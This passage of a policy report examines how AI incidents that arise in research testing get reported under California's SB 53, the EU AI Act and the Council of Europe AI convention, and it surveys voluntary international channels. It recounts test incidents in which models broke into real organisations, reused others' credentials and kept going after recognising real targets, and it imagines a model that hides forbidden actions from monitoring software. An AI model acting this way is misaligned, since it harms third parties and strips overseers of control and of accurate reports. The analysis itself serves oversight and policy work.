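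The duty to report covers only risk assessments that the company has done. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a company must report only the results of its risk assessments, and no law sets a minimum for those assessments, it has an incentive to do fewer of them or do them less carefully. SB 53 limits this incentive somewhat, because the company must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A summary written at the end of June could have described the events of 26 May and 26 June, but only if its writers knew of them and thought they had some bearing on catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

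A summary might not have been shared widely either. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of what companies disclose about internal use, because the federal government is the most likely to need that information. A foreign government would be even less likely to receive it.

The other route under SB 53 is the reporting of incidents in which a model deceives its own developer, which count even if no one is harmed. The law sensibly excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Safety researchers test whether a model will lie, and it may do so hundreds of times in an afternoon of running the same test. If each lie counted as an incident, most of the reports sent to the office in Sacramento would be about these tests.

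Yet some of the best evidence that a model is dangerous comes from these tests. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model hides forbidden actions from the monitoring software whenever it predicts that nobody will check. The developer might have to report this if it found it by accident, but not if it found it in a well-designed experiment. The government would then learn of the finding only through a quarterly summary or whatever the company publishes at release. The exclusion would do less damage if it covered single responses in a test but not the overall conclusion.

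The exclusion probably would not have helped OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident, because the test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke deception. Arnold and Llerena think the incident falls outside the definition for other reasons. It isn't clear that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than simply using every means they could find to finish the task. OpenAI's later report does not settle this, because it describes unauthorised accounts and channels but explains them as attempts to solve the evaluation. The hardest condition to meet is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", since the attack injured nobody and cost little money. A company would often have to investigate to establish whether these conditions were met. Illinois's SB 315 shares this definition with the Californian and New York laws, so a company covered by all three faces the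 same uncertainty under each.

### The testing incidents of 2026

In at least five cases that became public between July and September, models under test reached other people's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report give the most complete dates. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published an account of its own incident.

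| Case | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure | Who told whom | Did a government know first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI 21 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | Police knew of an attack by an unknown party. No confirmation that OpenAI told any government before 21 July |
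| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic contacted its testing partner and the three organisations on 27 July, and reached two of the three | None mentioned by Anthropic |
| AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models | 25–28 July | Date not established; contained about an hour later | 4 August | The institute published its findings | Yes, because the institute is part of the British government |
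| Meta | Not established | Not established | 5 August | Meta told the public | Not established |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | Not established | September | Google confirmed the case when *The Wall Street Journal* asked | Not established |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told the police about the attack without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July, an alarm that seemed unrelated went off on OpenAI's own network. The next day, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were investigating the same event. A government that had received one report about an outside attack and another about a misbehaving test could have made that comparison earlier, though not before 19 July,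 because OpenAI had nothing to report until its alarm went off.

It remains unclear what the US government knew about the incident and when. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had disclosed it to federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, cites a White House official as saying that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was briefed on OpenAI's disclosure, but gives no date for the briefing. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the American AI policy think tank IAPS, urges Congress to ask whether OpenAI has internal rules on when to report such an event to law enforcement or government. OpenAI has since described a new escalation protocol, which provides for notifying affected parties "where appropriate" but lists no notices to governments.

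In Anthropic's case, a mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment had left it connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that it was sealed. Three models broke into real organisations while looking for targets in what they mostly took to be an exercise. In the worst incident, a model copied credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data, and continued after recognising that the company was real. In another, software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything, which makes this case the more worrying one for anyone who relies on victims to report incidents.

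In the hospital case, the most reliable way for a government to learn of the event was a report from the victim. No victim could have reported these incidents, so Anthropic was the only possible source. It found them when OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted it to review 141,006 old test runs. By then, the earliest break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months.

Anthropic found all three incidents by Friday 24 July, notified the organisations on Monday and told the public on Thursday, which was quick by the standards of 2026. But the AI Security Institute ran its own tests from 25 to 28 July, after Anthropic had found the incidents and before it told the public. The institute ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of the runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by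 Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the three models that Anthropic had just found doing the same. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that some of the attempts to compromise outside systems succeeded, and that a second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day.

A phone call from San Francisco to London on the Friday might have prevented much of this. Anthropic's list of those it contacted before going public includes only its testing partner and the three organisations, though it may have made calls that it did not mention. The institute had OpenAI's public warning from 21 July, but it apparently did not know that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems when a test environment was open by mistake. In this case a government needed a research finding within a day, and no law on either side of the Atlantic would have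 required anyone to send it.

Google's confirmation came about four months after the test, so Fischer and Presta presumably count their "nearly two months" from when Google learned of the break-ins.

These cases fit the law even less well than the Hugging Face case does. Anthropic's models did not deceive Anthropic, and nobody was hurt, so SB 53 almost certainly did not apply. In the EU, much depends on whether each model was on the market on the day of its test. The internal research model broke into one company and stopped when it concluded that its target was real. For that model, Anthropic has the same defence as OpenAI, that the model was not on the market. Anthropic may not need that defence if the AI Act's definition of a serious incident is the standard, because stolen credentials and a few hundred rows of data are hard to describe as serious harm to property. The Code's five-day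 deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is again the best fit, but it is also unclear whether that deadline covers unreleased models.

### The dispute over early reporting

If harm comes too late as a trigger for reporting, the law needs an earlier one. The usual objection is that this would send the authorities too many false alarms. Models misbehave in tests so often that a duty to report every instance would be useless. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

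The number of reports depends heavily on the reporting threshold. One workable rule would require a report when a model under test gains access to, or acts against, someone else's system without permission. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed would qualify, or about one in 23,500. They would make three reports, because four of the runs hit the same organisation. The institute's ten runs, all from a single evaluation, would make one report. The rule would also have led OpenAI to report the use of strangers' credentials on Hugging Face on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, if the company had understood what it was seeing. It would have missed the June takeover of OpenAI's own package service, which in retrospect looks at least as important.

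The common solution is to tier reporting by severity. If a model escaped into someone else's system or seized administrator rights inside the company, the company would send a short notice within a day or so. Failed attempts and test results could wait for a periodic summary. The Decoder reports that METR, which has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving, wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to open the worst to investigations that independent researchers lead or review.

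Companies need similar tiers for their own use. OpenAI says it is developing severity levels that would cover attempts to break out of a test and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also says its staff are expected to pause the activity that triggered an alert if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. A law could require a notice whenever an alert reaches the company's highest level, which would add very little work for the company. But the company would decide which alerts belong at that level, and after the judgement its staff made on 27 June, a regulator would want a say in that decision.

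Arnold and Llerena suggest that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, may allow more relaxed timelines, so that companies can concentrate on containing the damage. Where a full report would get in the way, they would ask for a simple notice first and the details later. The Hugging Face case is a reason not to relax the deadline for that first notice. OpenAI published within a day of linking its agents to the attack, before it understood much of what had happened. Anthropic began its review two days later and by the next day had found three incidents that nobody had known about. If OpenAI had waited for its technical report on 26 August, the affected organisations would probably have spent another month unaware that a model had been in their systems.

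The worry about hazardous detail is better founded. A description of how a model escaped may help someone repeat it, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which weights to steal from a report that a certain unreleased model is exceptionally good at hacking. But a government receiving such a report seldom needs the method. To protect its own tests or networks, it mainly needs to know which model was involved, what kind of system the model reached, whether the activity has stopped and whom to call. The maker of the faulty software does need the technical details, and OpenAI gave them to JFrog long before publishing anything.

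Confidential filing addresses much of the remaining concern, including the exposure of trade secrets and victims' names. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations concerned but still explained what had gone wrong. The drawback of confidentiality is that it limits outside scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena observe that the public debate after OpenAI's first announcement brought in outside experts whose questions improved the inquiry. They also propose that companies could submit anonymous or combined reports, which would suit statistics on how often models misbehave. Such reports would be almost useless as warnings, because another laboratory cannot check its tests of a model without knowing which model it is.

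The strongest objection to reporting is that it may discourage testing. A developer that looks hard for dangerous behaviour will find more of it and so have more to report. So far, developers have some reason to be afraid. Anthropic reviewed its old tests on its own initiative, published what it found, and is now reportedly under investigation by the AI Office. OpenAI is also reportedly under investigation, after handing over documents it may not have been required to provide. The office would have nothing to ask a rival that never searched its own records. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, expected voluntary sharing between AI companies and the federal government to prove insufficient as the drawbacks of transparency grew, and the risk of investigation is one of those drawbacks.

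Arnold and Llerena would apply the same duty to every company and tie it to a minimum standard of assessment, so that a company gains nothing by not looking for risks. This argument is partly persuasive, but a company could still meet the minimum and skip the more revealing experiments. A regulator could detect this only if it understood testing about as well as the company does.

Protecting those who report would help a little. The Commission has said that a serious-incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, much as notifying a data breach under EU rules does not automatically lead to sanctions. The law firm act legal doubts that this principle will hold in practice, and developers will learn from the outcome of the AI Office's inquiries how far they can rely on it. A firmer promise would bar the authority from using a prompt report as evidence against the company that sent it, unless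 the company had concealed something or acted recklessly.

Employees need protection because a company can fail to report what its own staff have noticed. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A member of the internal team that saw agents on the internet in May might have qualified, but would have struggled to show a danger on that scale. The EU's whistleblower rules protect people who report infringements of the AI Act. If the research exemption in Article 2 excludes a test from the Act, what happens in the test may not be an infringement. An engineer in the EU who reported it to the authorities could then lack protection, just as her employer would have no duty under the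 Act.

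## The Council of Europe convention and its clause on exchanging information

None of the laws on reporting AI incidents in the EU, China, California and New York appears to oblige an authority to warn a government outside the EU. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law would do so if enough states ratified it. It requires its Parties (the states and organisations bound by it) to exchange information about AI, expressly including risks that arise in research. The convention is probably the closest governments have come to a binding rule on telling each other about research-stage risks, but in December 2026 it is still not in force, and the duty is loosely worded.

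### What Parties would have to exchange

Under Article 25(2) of the convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, the Parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The clause expressly includes risks and effects that have emerged from research and those connected with private companies.

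Article 25(2) covers effects that AI "may" have, so unlike most triggers in EU and Californian law, it does not require harm to have happened already. It therefore covers AI hazards as well as AI incidents. It also covers findings about what a model can do, because an "aspect" of AI does not have to be an event. For example, if government testers found that a new model could break into hospital networks unaided, the finding would qualify immediately.

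The information must still relate to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An attack on a hospital threatens the right to life, and copying a patient's file breaches their privacy. The takeover of the dormant German wiki is harder to connect to these subjects, because the thousands of unwanted messages posted there hardly affect anyone's rights. They may, however, show what the same agents could do to a site that people depend on.

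The clause covers positive effects as well as negative ones, so Parties can use it to pass on a safeguard that worked. The Council of Europe's explanatory report includes measures to prevent or reduce risks among the information Parties should share. But a reluctant government could also easily use the clause to look cooperative. It could send its partners a yearly digest of successful medical software, which would count as relevant and useful information, without mentioning a model that had escaped from a test.

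Each Party to the convention must declare whether it will apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that the EU and Norway chose to apply the chapters and Ukraine chose other measures. This choice does not affect Article 25, which is in Chapter VII, so a Party that regulates its developers lightly would still have to share what it knew about them.

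### Why the research exclusion does not apply to the exchange

Article 3(3) excludes research and development from the convention if the AI system is "not yet made available for use". A government does not have to make a laboratory's unfinished model meet the convention's transparency standards, for example. But the exclusion is "without prejudice to" Article 25(2), so the duty to exchange information still applies.

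The explanatory report confirms that the drafters intended this. Paragraph 33 describes the conditions under which they wanted to exempt research, and paragraph 35 adds that the exemption should not affect the exchange of information about risks arising in research. Paragraph 139 mentions research in two consecutive sentences. The repetition leaves little doubt that governments were supposed to share information about research risks even where they had no other duty under the convention. The explanatory report is not presented as an authoritative interpretation, but the treaty's own wording is clear enough on this point.

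If a company or agency tests a system in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, the whole convention applies, including the duties that Article 3(3) would otherwise remove. The AI Act's rules on real-world testing probably depend on what the company intended, but Article 3(3) depends only on how the company or agency carries out the test. Anthropic's accidentally connected tests would therefore probably fall under the whole convention.

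The convention's treatment of internal use is less clear, because Article 3(3) does not specify to whom a system must be available. A model that a developer's engineers use every day is arguably already available for use. But the explanatory report lists making a system available alongside supplying it, as a step before deployment, which suggests that the drafters had outside users in mind. Article 25(2), which covers the exchange of information, applies either way.

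The bigger problem is that a Party can share only what it knows. Article 16 requires Parties to have measures for identifying, monitoring and documenting the risks of AI, but the research exclusion removes this duty, among others. A Party would therefore have to share what it knew about excluded research but would not have to investigate it.

Article 25(2) would do most for findings by government testers and very little for findings that stay inside a company. Suppose the United States and Britain had both been Parties in July 2026. When Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations, the clause would have required nothing of the US government unless Anthropic had told it, and no law clearly obliged the company to do so. When the AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its own tests, the British government itself held the information, so other Parties could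 have argued that they should be told before the institute published its findings on 4 August.

### National security and defence

Two other exclusions have no exception for the exchange of information. Article 3(2) does not require a Party to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence altogether. Only the research exclusion mentions Article 25(2), so a government could fairly conclude that it has no duty to share anything about a military system.

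The national security exclusion is narrower than it looks. According to the explanatory report, it applies to an activity only to the extent that the activity relates to protecting national security, whether a public body or a private company carries it out. A commercial developer's test does not become a national security activity just because the result alarms an intelligence agency. If a system has both civilian and security uses, the convention still covers the civilian ones. It also covers ordinary police work, as long as national security is not at stake.

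Britain could still argue that the AI Security Institute tests models for hacking skill to protect national security. That argument would remove some of the most useful findings from the exchange, and nobody outside the British government would be well placed to contest it. A government might not even need the national security exclusion, since it could say that sharing a dangerous finding was not "appropriate".

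### No trigger, deadline, form, contact point or penalty

The convention contains no procedure for sending a warning under Article 25(2). Its other parts deal with similar matters, but for different purposes.

| Element | Nearest provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Information on aspects of AI that may have significant effects (Article 25) | A list of events or findings that a Party must report; each government judges what is significant |
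| Deadline | Two years for a Party's first report on implementation (Article 24) | Any time limit for a warning |
| Form | The Conference of the Parties decides the format of implementation reports (Article 24) | A list of facts that a warning must contain, and rules on keeping it confidential |
| Contact point | Each Party has one or more independent bodies to oversee compliance (Article 26) | A named office that sends and receives warnings |
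| Penalty | Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means (Article 29) | Any sanction for failing to share |

Article 36, titled "Notification", covers the notices that the Council of Europe's Secretary General sends about signatures, ratifications and other acts relating to the treaty. It does not give governments a channel for reporting incidents.

The lack of contact points would be the easiest omission to repair, since each Party would only have to name an office and keep its details up to date. Confidentiality would be harder to provide for. A government that holds a company's trade secrets, or a description of how a model escaped, needs to know who else will read its message, and Article 25(2) contains no assurance about that.

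Article 33 could create a further difficulty by letting federal states limit their obligations to fit the division of powers between their central government and constituent states. If the United States ratified with this reservation, the convention would bind the federal government but might only require it to encourage California to cooperate. California would still hold the reports that developers file under SB 53, and the federal government would have no duty to share reports it had not received.

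### The Conference of the Parties and the periodic reports

Once the convention is in force, representatives of the Parties will meet as the Conference of the Parties. Under Article 23, they will discuss problems in applying the convention, recommend how to interpret it and consider whether to add to it. They will also help each other exchange information about significant legal, policy and technological developments, including for the purposes of Article 25.

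The Conference could therefore discuss an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but it is poorly suited to warning anyone about it. The Secretary General convenes it when necessary, and must do so if the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, or a majority of the Parties requests it. The convention sets no fixed interval between meetings. A Party that discovered a dangerous flaw between meetings would have to contact the other governments itself.

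The reports under Article 24 are slower still. Each Party sends its first within two years of joining and further ones periodically, describing what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies. A report might mention a new law on AI incidents but would not normally describe an incident, and a government that learned of a flaw this way would learn of it long after it was found.

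### Status in December 2026

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. Signing it expresses support, but a state consents to be bound only when it ratifies. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a monthly record by its treaty office, shows that the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. That counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. On 28 October, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first member state to ratify, according to the October record. The November entries run to the 9th and include no further ratifications.

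The convention therefore appears to have two ratifications and needs at least three more, including at least two from member states. Web pages that say it entered into force in 2025 are wrong, because nobody had ratified it by then. If the missing ratifications all arrived in mid-December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027. The Conference would then have until April 2028 to adopt its rules of procedure, and the founding Parties' first reports would be due by April 2029.

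The Council of Europe counted 21 signatories to the convention when Albania signed on 15 June 2026. According to a Council of Europe brochure, they include all members of the G7, the group of large advanced economies. But the Dutch database lists no EU member state as a signatory, so the brochure presumably counts France, Germany and Italy through the EU's signature. Fourteen member states of the Council of Europe, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, have signed in their own name but not ratified.

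For an exchange about frontier models, which states join matters more than how many. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified. China has not signed, and neither has Australia, which took part in the negotiations. Even if the convention had been in force in September 2026 with the United States as a Party, Article 25(2) would not have required the United States to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, because the clause only encourages Parties to involve other states.

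Between EU member states, EU rules take precedence as long as they are compatible with the convention's purpose. In the hypothetical hospital case, Portugal and Ireland would still rely on the AI Act and NIS2. The convention would mainly matter for exchanges between the EU and countries outside it.

### Is the clause binding enough to be useful?

Article 25(2) leaves much to the discretion of the government holding the information, which decides whether the information is relevant and useful, whether its effects are significant and whether sharing it is appropriate. If the government decides against sharing, other Parties will usually be unable to prove a breach because they will not know what it withheld. The explanatory report's wording is even weaker, with "should" where the treaty has "shall".

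The sceptic's view fits a broader criticism of the convention. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls it "expressive hard law". He means that it is a binding treaty in form but so far works mostly as a signal. By signing, governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights, and the text is flexible enough to require little change at home. Signatories must not defeat the treaty's purpose before they ratify it, but it would be hard to show that withholding one warning did that.

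The opposite reading relies on the drafting. In the same article, Parties "are encouraged" to involve outsiders and to strengthen cooperation on preventing harm, but they "shall" exchange information, so the drafters evidently chose the stronger word on purpose. They also exempted the clause from the research exclusion, which would have been pointless if they had thought the clause had no effect. The French text, which is equally authentic, has "le cas échéant", roughly "should the case arise", which sounds more like a condition to be met than a grant of discretion.

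This reading is the better one, though it implies only a small duty. "As appropriate" gives a Party wide discretion over each piece of information, but a Party would find it hard to justify testing frontier models for years without telling the others anything. So Article 25(2) is probably binding, in that complete and lasting silence would breach it. A government that urgently needs information about a particular model cannot rely on this duty to get it.

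The clause is more useful as a basis for a procedure. The Conference could recommend that each Party name a contact point, and that Parties consider it appropriate to share information whenever a model under test has acted against computers in another Party's territory. Such a recommendation would not be legally binding, but according to the explanatory report, Parties are expected to take it into account in good faith. Portfolio also notes that the Conference is not a court and cannot impose sanctions, but could create shared expectations over time.

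A binding deadline would be harder to get. Every Party must accept an amendment before it takes effect, and the drafters meant amendments mainly for minor procedural and technical changes. They expected larger changes to be made through separate protocols, and the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. A protocol on incidents could include what Article 25(2) lacks, as notification treaties in other fields do, but the governments that joined would have to negotiate and ratify it first.

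Such a procedure could be useful even without the United States. The EU could use the AI Office's reports from American developers to share some information that otherwise only the developers' home state would have, provided that it had confidentiality arrangements with the other Parties. The other Parties could share what their own institutions had noticed. If OpenAI wrote to five universities in five countries, the five governments would at least have an agreed reason to compare the messages.

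## Voluntary multilateral channels

Governments can exchange information about AI risks without a treaty, and several voluntary arrangements already collect it across borders. Most pool general knowledge about what tends to go wrong with AI systems and make it available to anyone. None of the channels in the table has a procedure for sending an urgent warning from one government to another. Such a warning has to reach someone who can act on it within hours or days, and it may contain details that the sender does not want published.

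| Channel | What goes in | Who supplies it | Who can see it | How fast it moves | Research findings? | China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News of incidents and hazards | News outlets, through an automated feed | Anyone | 1 to 4 days after the news | Only if the press covers them | Not an OECD member |
| AI Incident Database | Reports of harm from AI | Anyone; editors decide what to include | Anyone | No fixed time | Some, usually once public | No government runs it |
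| Hiroshima Process reporting framework | Descriptions of how companies manage risk | AI developers | Anyone | Occasional reports | No, only how companies test | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Testing methods and lessons from joint tests | Public institutes of ten members | Members; anyone, once published | Months | Yes, mainly about method | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Scientific evidence | Independent experts | Anyone | About once a year, with updates | Yes, mostly once published | Yes, among the states that commissioned it |
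| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Scientific evidence; views of governments and others | 40 experts; participants in the Dialogue | Anyone | About once a year | Yes, through the panel | Yes, as a UN member |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Six American companies | The same six | No published deadline | Yes | No |

### What the OECD monitor collects from the news

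The OECD's monitor relies on news reports. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". The monitor takes only events that involve AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

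The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as reporting a hazard. Another model writes the summary and fills in details such as the severity and the country, using three articles from highly ranked outlets. Finally, the system compares the new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and merges any that match. All of these models come from OpenAI, which was also the source of many of the year's incidents.

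The OECD's description contains two different daily rates, about 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another, but no total. At those rates, the current method, which dates from November 2024, would have produced roughly 7,600 to 23,000 entries by December 2026, in addition to older ones that the OECD is reclassifying.

The number of entries in the monitor is not a reliable count of events. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage will likely be recorded as a separate event. This probably explains why the monitor has two entries, with different labels, for the break-in at Hugging Face. An official who finds a surprising label should read the articles listed under it.

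The monitor picks up stories soon after they reach the press, because it runs every day on events from one to four days earlier. The longer delay comes before publication. For example, the monitor had nothing to collect about the break-ins by Anthropic's models until the company disclosed them months later.

The press reports some harm without mentioning AI. In the invented case of the Portuguese hospital, local newspapers would probably report a cyberattack or a computer failure. The monitor would not pick up the story, because nobody outside the developer knew that an agent had locked the database. The monitor also records the country where an event occurred, which is hard to choose when a test in California leads to a break-in somewhere else. A government that looks only at entries for its own country could miss an incident that affects it.

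Research-stage risks are the largest omission. In September 2026, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, citing Axios, reported that the two companies and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by models. Many were not public, and most had caused no known harm. These cases may outnumber everything the monitor has collected since 2024.

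Trends in the data need the same caution. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some are receiving a shrinking share of the coverage. The decline could reflect less harm or a loss of interest among editors.

The OECD is developing an open submission process based on its common reporting form, and it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Submissions could bring in events that no journalist has noticed, but they would go into a public collection, which is the wrong place for details of an unfixed flaw.

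### Why the AI Incident Database has few partners

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and relies on human editors. Readers can subscribe to notices of new entries, which are the closest thing to an alert that either collection offers.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that when he started the AI Incident Database in 2018, he wanted it to be one collection among many and expected companies and governments to gather and share their own incident data. He writes that this has not happened in the way he hoped.

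McGregor thinks companies have the best information and the most to lose by writing it down. An incident record documents harm, which a person suing for damages has to prove, and a court may order the company to hand the record over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the result. Many companies do keep bug reports, user complaints and lists of model flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". A government may well learn more by asking a company for those than by asking for its "AI incidents".

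Governments hold back because a public record of harm could make powerful companies liable, which creates political resistance. Sharing information about software vulnerabilities meets much less resistance, since governments have done it for a long time and most people accept that it helps everyone. McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, label them as such, and widen the collection later. He sees some promise in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026. It would define the kinds of incident and lead towards federal reporting, which would be voluntary at first.

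McGregor wrote this less than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and later events seem to support his advice. Most of the agent incidents that became public in 2026 involved access to other people's systems. A government with an office for AI security incidents could have referred them to that office.

But vulnerability reporting is only partly suited to AI. It works because there is a flaw to name and usually a patch to install. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the company Suzu Labs points out that when a model finds and uses access it should not have had, there may be neither. Starting with security would also leave out, at first, cases such as wrongful arrests based on facial recognition.

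### What companies report under the Hiroshima Process

In 2023, through the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD runs the reporting framework in which these organisations describe how they follow the code. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round, and the OECD published their reports in 2025.

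Under the code, developers should work towards sharing information about incidents, and in the questionnaire they describe how they do so. Their answers therefore cover procedures, such as how staff handle an incident or how outsiders can report a flaw. A foreign official can use the answers to check what a company has said it will do, but not to find out that something has gone wrong.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the framework's May 2026 update adds data sources, alongside efforts to get more organisations to use the OECD's classification of incidents. A common classification would make companies' accounts easier to compare if those accounts covered particular incidents. The G7 leaders discussed incident sharing at Évian in June, but their final texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process.

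The code has not produced a settled practice even among companies that report under it. An OpenAI spokesperson said in September 2026 that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, evaluation and deployment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. OpenAI was writing its own framework. If each developer does the same, governments will receive reports that use different thresholds and are hard to compare.

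### How the safety institutes test together

The network of AI safety institutes brings together the people in government best able to understand a research finding. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States; China is not a member.

The institutes founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator.

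Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint tests. In the pilot, in November 2024, they tested the same model on two platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and documented what each member had done, which let them see how differences in method affected the scores. The network's published lessons are about the testing process rather than the model's results.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise. Its aim, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), was to make evaluations work better across different languages. The members tried harmful requests in ten languages and found that a model's safeguards did not hold equally well in all of them. This matters to governments whose citizens rarely use English, because a developer's English-language test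 results may make a product look safer than it is in the languages those citizens use.

In July 2025 the members held their third joint testing exercise, this time on AI agents. The network's own account, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), lists the subjects as fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025) adds that the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The AI Security Institute lists representatives of nine members among the participants, but none from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Here too, the members were more interested in learning how to test agents than in what any particular agent could do.

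This work is indirectly useful for warnings. Suppose the Japanese institute tells the Canadian one that a new model succeeded in 30% of attempts to break into a simulated network. The Canadian institute can conclude little from that figure unless it knows how many tries the model had, what tools it could use and how hard the testers worked to bring out its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, which covers these matters and advises evaluators on setting objectives, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full capability and keeping logs.

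Those subjects do not include how to alert another member. Members have only begun to settle what information they should share with each other. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as one of the questions left open in San Diego. The Canadian institute has since argued for openness about the purpose and method of a test, and "selective disclosure" of sensitive material such as cyber datasets and ways to bypass a model's safeguards. That approach would suit warnings quite well, since the recipient seldom needs such details.

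The events of July 2026 gave the network an obvious occasion to go further. Its members met in Seoul that month and discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents. The British institute's tests went wrong within weeks of the meeting, which gave any other member testing the same models an immediate reason to check its own environment. The institute may have called its partners before publishing its findings, but no known network rule required it to.

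### The scientific reports and the UN

Two expert bodies review the evidence on AI risks for governments, and China is involved in both. Thirty nations, including China, commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, led the 96 experts who worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026.

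The report is well suited to research-stage risks because its experts can use experimental results whether or not anyone was hurt. An interim update in October 2025, for example, presented new evidence that AI systems were becoming difficult to monitor and control. But the experts mostly rely on published evidence, so a developer's unpublished finding about a model in internal use would normally be left out.

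The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider remit that includes the economy, culture and human rights. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it, and its 40 members come from all five UN regions. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the panel completed its first report in three months.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns chiefly in its *Preliminary Report* that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. The panel also notes that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear, a dilemma that applies to the panel's own work. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

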